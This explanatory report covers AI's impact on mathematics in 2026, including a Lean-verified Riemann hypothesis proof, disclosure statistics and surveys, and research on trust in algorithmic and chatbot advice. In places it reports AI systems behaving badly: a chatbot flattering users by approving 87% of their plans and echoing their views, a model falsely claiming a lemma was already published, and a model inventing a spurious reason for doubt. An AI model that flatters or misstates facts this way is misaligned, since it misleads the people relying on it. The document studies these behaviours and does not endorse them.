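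In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down. Much of the argument that followed was about credit rather than ability. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the announcement a milestone, but stressed that the solution's strategy was close to one three mathematicians had already suggested. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had taken up the proof after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

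On 20 November, 16 months after Litt's "Obviously not", Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge published no readable explanation with it. He first claimed that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this number was a joke and said the real length was about 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof since 2000. In *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw,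 2026), the institute's president says that its rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that it has not decided whether to pay.

These statements come mostly from well-known people, and no one has surveyed mathematicians with the same question before and after these results. Disclosures in mathematicians' papers give a broader picture.

### A quarter of new papers

Mathematicians usually post papers on the website arXiv before a journal publishes them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of these preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% in August. It also found that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) separately counted all 32,944 mathematics submissions between 1 March and 20 August. The table gives percentages calculated from their monthly totals. A paper can appear in several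 columns.

| Month in 2026 | Disclosed any AI use | Help with language or formatting | Help with constructing proofs | Any substantive help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.7% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| April | 5.5% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| May | 7.8% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| June | 9.3% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| July | 14.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| August (to the 20th) | 24.1% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 14.1% |

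The two counts agree closely on the total but not on how many papers received serious help. Their different definitions of serious help probably explain much of the gap. For Jin and colleagues, "substantive" help includes checking a proof or translating it into Lean, which many authors would not call a substantial research contribution. They had an AI model classify the papers and quote the passage supporting each answer, and people have not finished checking its work.

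Some of the increase must come from greater openness. Scientists have rarely disclosed AI use, and He and Bu (2025) found that use of AI writing tools grew just as fast in journals with a policy on it as in journals without one. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that only one in 40 papers suspected of using such tools disclosed it. Mathematicians must already have been more open than that in March, when 4.7% disclosed AI use. At a disclosure rate of one in 40, that figure would mean 190% of papers had used AI. In June the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, called for full disclosure. The Aperiodical reports that arXiv bans authors for a year if a submission contains clear evidence that they did not check AI-generated text. That rule could encourage careful authors to describe what they did,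 or discourage nervous ones from disclosing AI use.

But greater openness probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it did, about one paper in ten would already have used AI to construct proofs in March, and nine out of ten of those papers would not have disclosed it. Only a month earlier, Computational Complexity had compared AI to an early-career graduate student, good at searching the literature and drafting papers. Disclosed help with proofs also grew tenfold, while disclosed help with language grew less than fivefold. Much of the growth in help with proofs is therefore probably new use. The growth in language help could be mostly new disclosure, since chatbots had been able to correct a mathematician's English for years.

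Disclosure also varied widely between fields. Over the whole period, 11.7% of papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, disclosed substantive AI help, compared with 1.9% in numerical analysis, which develops methods of calculation. Jin and colleagues could not determine whether AI is better at combinatorics or people in that field are more eager to try it and more willing to admit using it.

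### Early-career mathematicians

Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers have more at stake than professors with permanent jobs. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports an online survey that 268 of them completed between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Three MIT mathematicians ran the survey and asked colleagues at other universities to send it to their departments. It also spread by word of mouth and through group chats at conferences. The respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and about 85% were graduate students.

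Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. A student whose estimated chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would count the same as one who had given up, so the figure doesn't show how many plan to leave. The question followed one that mentioned AI but did not mention AI itself, and worries about research funding may have contributed to the answers. People who were upset about AI probably had more reason to take part. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn against general claims about what mathematicians believe. Nearly all the answers arrived before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems.

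Most respondents evidently use AI anyway. Of the 181 who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% (about 112 people) paid for it themselves. About 186 respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Since only 268 people took part, at least 30 must have been in both groups, paying for AI themselves while their careers came to look less secure.

The written answers suggest why. One respondent would rather never use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with those who did, and would gladly follow a common rule limiting its use. Another's adviser expected heavy use. A third got more done with AI but was "much more pessimistic about the future", because it might soon take over the remaining tasks too. Several had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work because they feared a listener would give the problem to an AI model and publish first. One research group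 had presented a problem to a visiting student, who then sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof.

Others were pleased. Some said AI helped them understand papers faster or freed them from routine calculations, and one hoped that an abundance of AI-generated theorems would end the pressure to publish as much as possible. A few were unimpressed. One tried AI on a small lemma and got a faulty proof, along with a claim it could not support that the result was well known and already published. Someone who tries a single example with one model may form a very different opinion from a colleague who uses another model every day.

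### Belief in the tools without approval

Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He predicted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would soon be much better than professional mathematicians at what they currently do. He is among the strongest believers in AI's ability, and this belief makes him pessimistic about the profession and worried about AI's safety.

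Yu Deng, another of that year's medallists, is more hopeful. He expects mathematicians to supply new theories and AI to handle the technical details, and thinks they will redefine "technical details" as the tools improve. In a 2014 book, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg similarly predicted that people would reclassify whatever machines learned to do as mere computation. Here the AI effect serves to protect a profession rather than belittle a machine. That protection lasts only while there is something AI cannot do. Tsimerman doubts that there will be, because people used to say that AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would never get beyond contest problems.

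Litt's optimism doesn't depend on such a limit. He imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem and guides who can explain each one. A mathematician there would still have work, he argues, and would immediately start asking questions. Collas (2026) likewise holds in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the product of mathematics has always been human understanding, and that theorems are a by-product. On this view, mathematicians would still have plenty to do even if AI could prove everything, although neither argument shows that universities would pay them to do it.

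A well-known case from before AI suggests that proofs can even damage a field. Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but he explained them less well, and other mathematicians left the area. In July, Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, warned that a computer might soon verify a major result that no human could understand or explain. Four months later, a computer verified the Riemann hypothesis with a proof that no human could understand or explain.

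Some mathematicians want to oppose AI rather than adjust to it. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) accused AI companies of valuing technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. It urged mathematicians not to depend on AI models, or the companies that own them, in their research. The association also wrote that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, but that answers only the last objection. A correct proof can still be impossible to read, and a company can still control the tool that produced it.

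Feelings about colleagues who join these companies can also be strong. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* repeats a speaker's report that at least five young participants at an August conference thought such colleagues deserved to be shamed. The report is second-hand, and about 100 of those present were students or early-career researchers, so it shows that the view exists but not that it is common. A mathematician's use of AI can also vary between projects. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes two collaborations, one that excludes AI on ethical grounds and one that embraces it.

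One respondent to the early-career survey proposed, as a compromise, that journals refuse any paper whose author could not supply a video lecture explaining it, so that someone in the field would understand the proof even if AI generated it. A video cannot show who had the idea, and an author could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote. But the rule would still require someone to learn the argument well enough to present it in public.

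### What a machine-checked proof does for trust

When mathematicians read an ordinary proof, they rely partly on the author's care and on the referees who checked it. A proof in Lean spells out every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this verification reduces the need for people to check the same work repeatedly. Verification also makes the source of a proof largely irrelevant to its correctness, because the kernel applies the same rules whether Knuth or Claude wrote it.

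People still have to check that the proof proves what its author claims. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), Buzzard published four tests for AI-generated Lean proofs on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof passed all four.

1. The statement must be right. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined, so Alpöge could not word the problem to suit his answer.
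2. The code must compile. Dozens of people built it and obtained the same file.
3. The code must prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found an exact match.
4. The proof must be valid. Several checkers, by different programmers in different languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported most of these checks on the day of the release. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker verified the whole proof in less than half an hour. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the verdict came from the checkers rather than from Claude, and other people obtained the same results on their own computers.

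Proof checkers can also have bugs, which could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs and found some in Lean's kernel and other checkers. A false proof is much less likely to pass several independent checkers, since all of them would have to miss the same error. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

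Machine checking removes nearly all doubt about whether a proof is correct, so mathematicians can accept Claude's proof without trusting Claude. Some programmers similarly trust AI when they can easily verify its output.

Trust becomes necessary again when AI writes mathematics in ordinary prose. In August, Alpöge published a nearly 100-page paper, written with Claude, about a problem in six-dimensional geometry. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was very poorly written. One respondent to the early-career survey lost several weeks because an AI-generated paper on a closely related subject was so unclear that even its human authors could not explain it.

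Lawyers and doctors can check far less of their work this way. A computer can confirm that a court case exists or that a dose is below the recommended maximum. But there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a contract to protect a client, and whether a drug will help a patient depends on facts about the patient's body that cannot be derived from axioms. A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis may have only the patient's outcome to judge it by, and sometimes the outcome does not show whether the diagnosis was right. The speed at which some mathematicians changed their minds is therefore a poor guide to how quickly lawyers or doctors will, or should, come to trust AI.

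## Experiments on taking advice from machines and on admitting to AI use

Psychologists use a simple experiment to study how much people rely on a machine's advice when they cannot check it. Each participant estimates something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then sees advice and may revise the estimate. Everyone gets the same advice, but the researchers tell half of the participants that it came from people and the other half that it came from an algorithm, a fixed procedure for calculating an answer. If the two halves revise their estimates by clearly different amounts, the stated source is almost certainly the reason.

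The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moves towards the advice as a share of the whole distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 40 units, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first guess. Averages can mislead, since an average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the participants adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

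Weight of advice measures reliance, and more reliance is not always better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) write in *Algorithm appreciation* that a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen stranger should usually give it a weight of 0.5, because there is no reason to trust either guess more and averaging them partly cancels their errors. People typically give such advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35. Advice that averages hundreds of guesses should get a weight close to 1.

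### After people see a mistake

The best-known evidence that people avoid algorithms comes from a different design, in which participants choose between a person's forecasts and a machine's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants forecast how well real students had done compared with their classmates, and could earn a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's.

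Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate their forecasts were, some saw how accurate the model was, some saw both, and some saw neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, on average, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes had little effect on participants' confidence in themselves.

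This was understandable in the business school task, where the model missed by an average of 23 percentiles and the participants by 27, a difference that is hard to notice over 15 forecasts. But Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task in which participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model missed by about four ranks and the participants by about eight, and people who had seen the model's results still chose it less often than people who had not. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

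The researchers called this behaviour algorithm aversion. Other writers have since used the term for a general dislike of machine advice, which the experiments did not show. Participants who had not seen the model make mistakes either preferred it or were about evenly divided.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to forecast the mathematics scores of 20 school pupils, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% did. They changed the forecasts by less than five percentiles on average, and made better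 forecasts than those who could not make changes.

Participants in such studies tend to think that algorithms are better on average but that people are better at spotting exceptions. Letting them intervene eases their worry about exceptions, even if they seldom do so. Chatbot users have this control because they can edit any draft, which may have helped chatbots spread, though the experiments did not test this.

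### When people prefer the machine

In each of four experiments, Logg and colleagues found that participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. This result, the opposite of algorithm aversion, is known as algorithm appreciation. The advice was an average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either source.

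| What participants estimated | Weight of advice from people | Weight of advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight in a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one person would like another on a date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight, with a single human adviser | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The difference is modest in practice. In the first experiment, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164. Someone who first guessed 143 and relied on the advice as much as the average participant would have ended at 149 after hearing it from people and at 152 after hearing it from an algorithm. Both groups relied too little on the advice, so relying more on the algorithm made estimates more accurate.

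The result of the dating experiment surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict it, and on average they expected participants to give advice from people 0.14 more weight than advice from the algorithm.

Participants may also have assumed that an algorithm draws on more information than a person does, which would be a sensible reason to prefer it. In another experiment, the researchers told participants that the algorithm used the estimates of 314 people and that the human adviser was one of them. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's (0.34 against 0.24), but still far too little, since the ideal weight was nearly 1.

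### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in what the participants knew and what choice they had explain much of the conflict. The table combines choices from the studies by Logg and colleagues and Dietvorst and colleagues.

| Choice | What participants knew about the model's errors | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant's estimate or the model's | Nothing | 88% |
| Their own estimate or the model's | Nothing | 66% |
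| Their own forecasts or the model's | It misses by 17.5 percentiles on average | 32% |
| Their own forecasts or the model's, with up to 10 of its 20 forecasts open to change | It misses by 17.5 percentiles on average | 73% |

The first two rows differ only in whose judgement was the alternative to the model. People preferred the model in both cases, but less often when the alternative was their own judgement. Overconfidence probably explains much of this gap, since participants rated their own accuracy above that of a fellow participant. In one of the 2015 studies, people also chose the model less often when a more generous bonus rule made them more confident in their own forecasts.

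The drop from 66% to 32% fits the idea that knowledge of errors puts people off, although the tasks and participants also differed. Unlike most participants in these experiments, chatbot users have often seen the machine make mistakes. They have also seen it succeed many times and can ask it to correct an error, so it's hard to say how far the 2015 result applies to them.

Expertise also affects how people use advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security. Members of the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, which made their forecasts less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The comparison involves only three forecasts, and the two groups differed in many other ways (67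 of the 70 professionals were men). Still, the result fits research on doctors, recruiters and judges who underuse algorithms' recommendations.

The type of task also affects the result. Earlier studies found that people relied more on friends than on recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes. In another study, participants who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. This doesn't contradict Logg's finding, because Logg's participants compared an algorithm with ordinary people rather than an expert, and people may trust an algorithm more than a stranger but less than a doctor.

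### What newer studies show

Researchers have now pooled hundreds of such comparisons in meta-analyses. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, consumers responded less favourably to AI than to people, by 0.21 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen response to a person would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to AI about 56% of the time.

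Zehnle and colleagues found that this small aversion had shrunk further, approaching zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of performance and competence. It was smaller in more realistic studies and larger for robots than for plain algorithms. Some of the decline could reflect changes in what researchers test. The decline also mostly concerns how well people think AI performs, rather than whether they approve of its effects on society.

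A second large review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), looked for a rule to predict which reaction occurs. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated the tasks in more than 160 studies on how capable AI seemed and how much each task called for personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise, they preferred a person. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu says people make this judgement case by case.

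The rule explains the preference for doctors, because patients usually think their own case is special. It fits Logg's dating experiment less well, since whether Julia will find a particular man funny seems a very personal matter. But participants were only predicting Julia's reaction, and they might have felt differently if an algorithm had been choosing partners for them.

Most of this research concerns algorithms that give a number or a recommendation, rather than language models that hold a conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final analysis covered 572 people, including those who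 acted as advisers.

Participants thought the chatbot more rational, convincing and trustworthy than human advisers. The difference in trustworthiness was 0.92 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen chatbot conversation would be rated more trustworthy than a randomly chosen human one about three times in four. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, though the margins of error are wide enough that a real difference of a few pounds is also possible.

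The chatbot's advice differed from the human advisers', so the high ratings do not show a preference for the AI label. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. The human advisers were also strangers from a website for paid research, not experts or friends.

The chatbot also flattered people more, approving of the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the prize, it recommended giving everything to charity all 20 times. In conversations with participants, it suggested giving an average of only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to each person's views. Advice that mostly confirms a plan gives people little reason to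 change it, which may be why participants rated the adviser highly without changing what they did.

On balance, the evidence now suggests that people are not generally averse to machine advice. They readily accept it for questions with a factual answer, but less readily when they are experts, have seen the machine fail, or want someone to treat their case as special. Even when people trust a machine, they may give its advice less weight than it deserves.

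### The same work with a different label

People judge finished work differently from advice. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when told they were AI-generated rather than human-made. The review also reports that readers rated news articles more favourably when they believed a person had written them, although computer-written versions scored higher for credibility when readers did not know the source. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that AI-generated advertisements likewise lost some of their lead over human ones once people knew the source.

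In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers rate an engineer as less competent when they believe the engineer used AI. All the reviewers saw identical code, so they could in principle have judged it on its merits. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

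In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked a random sample of 5,023 American adults how they would feel in similar situations if they learned afterwards that AI had been involved. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports their answers.

| What AI was involved in | More negative | No change |
|---|---|---|
| A political candidate's speech | 71% | 25% |
| A decision on a loan | 57% | 35% |
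| A news article | 56% | 36% |
| A painting | 49% | 48% |
| A doctor's treatment recommendation | 45% | 41% |
| A customer service conversation | 41% | 53% |
| A song | 38% | 58% |

Unfamiliarity with AI cannot be the main reason for these reactions. Adults under 30 use AI the most, yet 66% of them said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of people aged 65 or over. The answers are predictions about imaginary situations, and someone who says they would like a song less might keep playing it.

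Whether a lower rating is a mistake depends on what the work is for. Someone who values a painting as an expression of a person's experience has good reason to value it less after learning that no person painted it. A voter who hears a moving speech wants to know what the candidate believes. For a news article, the main question is accuracy, and a reader who cannot check the facts may reasonably treat the label as a clue, although it will mislead them if the article is correct.

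Labelling some work also affects how people see unlabelled work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that when only some items carry a warning about disputed content, people find the others more credible. The same paper describes an experiment with profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by people. An AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. In a mixture, a label singles out a host as having taken a short cut, which it can't do if every host uses AI.

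This suggests that the penalty could weaken as AI use becomes normal, and other findings suggest that it has limits. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels had few effects beyond lowering accuracy ratings. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news writing, found that some ways of disclosing AI use did not produce the expected loss of trust.

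### Judgements of people who use AI

*LLM or Human?* describes a study in which people trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its writer had used AI, but thought writers who had used it were less qualified. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied such judgements at work in four experiments, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

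In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to mention the tool. The second experiment suggests that their concerns were justified. Its 1,215 participants read descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from other sources or not at all. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation.

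In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and those who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had done, so prejudice could cost them money. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it, while managers who used it often tended to choose daily users. In the fourth experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was a digital task that obviously suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users had a slight advantage.

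The participants judged strangers from short descriptions. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for an employee already known for hard work.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on trust in people who admit to using AI, with more than 5,000 participants according to their university. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. If these percentages are drops in average ratings, a professor who would have scored 5 out of 7 would score 4.2.

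Trust in people who admitted to using AI fell even when they said they had used it only for proofreading or that a person had checked the output. It also fell among participants who used AI often, although *LLM or Human?* notes that it fell less among those with a positive view of AI. Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use.

The same two researchers have since replicated the basic result. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they propose that disclosure makes a person's way of working seem unusual, which makes the person seem less committed and then less authentic. Their experiment fits this sequence, but participants gave all their ratings after reading the same short scenario, so it is difficult to establish that one impression caused the next. A replication by other researchers would also be useful.

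Other teams have also found a penalty for using AI, but not a universal one. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticised the use of AI much less for practical tasks, such as coding or scheduling, than for social tasks that are supposed to show that one cares. An AI-written wedding speech may disappoint the couple even if it is excellent. Technical work is not exempt, however, since the reviewers in Acar's study penalised AI-assisted code. *Inspired or entitled?* adds that as AI becomes standard, a colleague's use of it reveals less about them, and people may pay more attention to the results.

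### Hiding AI use, and avoiding it

A penalty for using AI can change behaviour in two ways. People may use AI less, or they may use it without telling anyone.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured the first effect in a real job. He hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and offered the best of them further work at double the pay. A human resources specialist would help decide who got it. Some workers learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others learned that the specialist would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

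When their reliance on AI was visible rather than private, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had no good reason to hold back, since they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Almog found that telling workers the specialist already knew about their strong records didn't help.

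These workers seem to have under-relied on AI because they feared looking unsure of themselves. Lower trust in the AI doesn't explain it, since the recommendations were equally good in both groups and only the audience differed. Workers who learned that their public feedback would mention their AI use were more than twice as likely to want that feedback to praise their confidence in their own judgement. Experts who ignore an algorithm may have similar motives, which experiments with anonymous participants would miss.

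Almog later had some of the same workers evaluate one another and tied their pay to choosing an accurate partner. They penalised each other slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's recommendations than for one wrong answer. All of them had done the job with AI themselves, so people can evidently rely on a tool and still think less of others who do.

When nobody can see how a person works, hiding AI use is easier than giving it up. Suppose admitting to it lowers students' trust in a professor by 16%, and exposure by someone else would lower it by 24% (the second figure is invented for the example). A professor who cares only about trust does better by hiding AI use as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds (16/24). Since AI-written text is hard to identify, many people probably think their own risk is much lower. A rule that requires disclosure, without any means of checking,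 would then mainly penalise the people who obey it.

Surveys suggest that employees often hide their use of AI. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* cites a worldwide survey of more than 48,000 people in which 57% of employees disguised their use. In *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, anxiety about disclosure and fear of seeming less competent were the two strongest predictors of hidden use. This is a correlation, and hiding their use may have made consultants more anxious. Some employees also hide AI use because their employer bans it, or because they have put confidential information into a chatbot.

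When people hide their AI use, it looks rarer than it is. If 60 people in an office of 100 use AI and 57% of them hide it, their colleagues can see only about 26 users. Using AI will then seem unusual, which is one of the impressions that Schilke and Reimann connect with lower trust. Colleagues are also more likely to recognise AI-assisted work when it is bad, because invented references and clumsy phrases reveal the use of AI. Good work passes as the employee's own, so it doesn't improve AI's reputation.

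The same motives can distort surveys. Almog cites a study by Ling and colleagues (2025) in which students under-reported their AI use even in a university survey with little at stake. Under-reporting is probably less common in anonymous national polls, and employees whose managers demand AI use may exaggerate theirs. But a person who uses a chatbot every day may still tell colleagues, and perhaps a pollster, that they disapprove of people who do. People are therefore likely to speak less favourably about AI in public than their private use of it would suggest.

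## Experiments on what makes trust well or badly calibrated

Chatbot users often have to judge an answer by its length, how sure it sounds, and whether it comes with reasons or links. Each of these cues can raise trust, but a cue improves calibration only if it raises trust in right answers more than in wrong ones.

### Length and stated confidence

When a language model chooses an answer, it also calculates how probable that answer is compared with the alternatives. These probabilities match the model's accuracy fairly well, but users rarely see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence.

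The researchers gave 350 multiple-choice exam questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, another 350 to Google's PaLM2, and 336 trivia questions to GPT-4o mini. For the exam questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

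To measure calibration, the researchers grouped these estimates by size and compared each group with the facts:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of estimates in the group × difference between average estimate and share of answers correct)

If people give a group of answers an 85% chance of being right and only 55% of them are, the difference for that group is 30 points. But someone who says "55%" about every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time has no calibration error, even though their estimates don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers therefore also calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one.

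People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on the examination questions this was mainly because they believed the answers too readily. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, people rated the right one as more likely to be correct only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' probabilities. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the people reading the models' explanations.

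In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest responses contained only the answer and the statement of confidence. People believed the answer more when the model sounded surer and when the explanation was longer, though long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

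A model told to sound unsure can also invent a reason for doubt. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. In the "not sure" version of its answer, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Stated confidence helps people judge a model's answers when it matches the model's probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct in cases where the two matched. They discarded, for example, cases where a model had written "I am sure" about an answer to which it gave a low probability. In the remaining data, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This evidence is promising, but nobody in the study used a chatbot that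 chose its wording this way.

Even in the simulation, people's own answers to the examination questions did not become more accurate. Across all these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little when people have no better answer and cannot look one up. It would help more in ordinary life, where they can ask a doctor or put off a decision.

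### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on whether explanations and links help people decide when to follow an AI system. 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented system called Theta. Participants did not know that Theta was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Its answers came alone, with an explanation by GPT-4o, with three links, or with both. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

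| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether or not it was right. Without links, participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 on a seven-point scale and the justification for right answers at 5.52. GPT-4o's justifications were evidently about as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones, so the quality of the writing didn't help readers tell them apart. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without links, 71% of participants wanted to ask one after a right answer with no explanation, compared with 28% after a right answer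 with an explanation.

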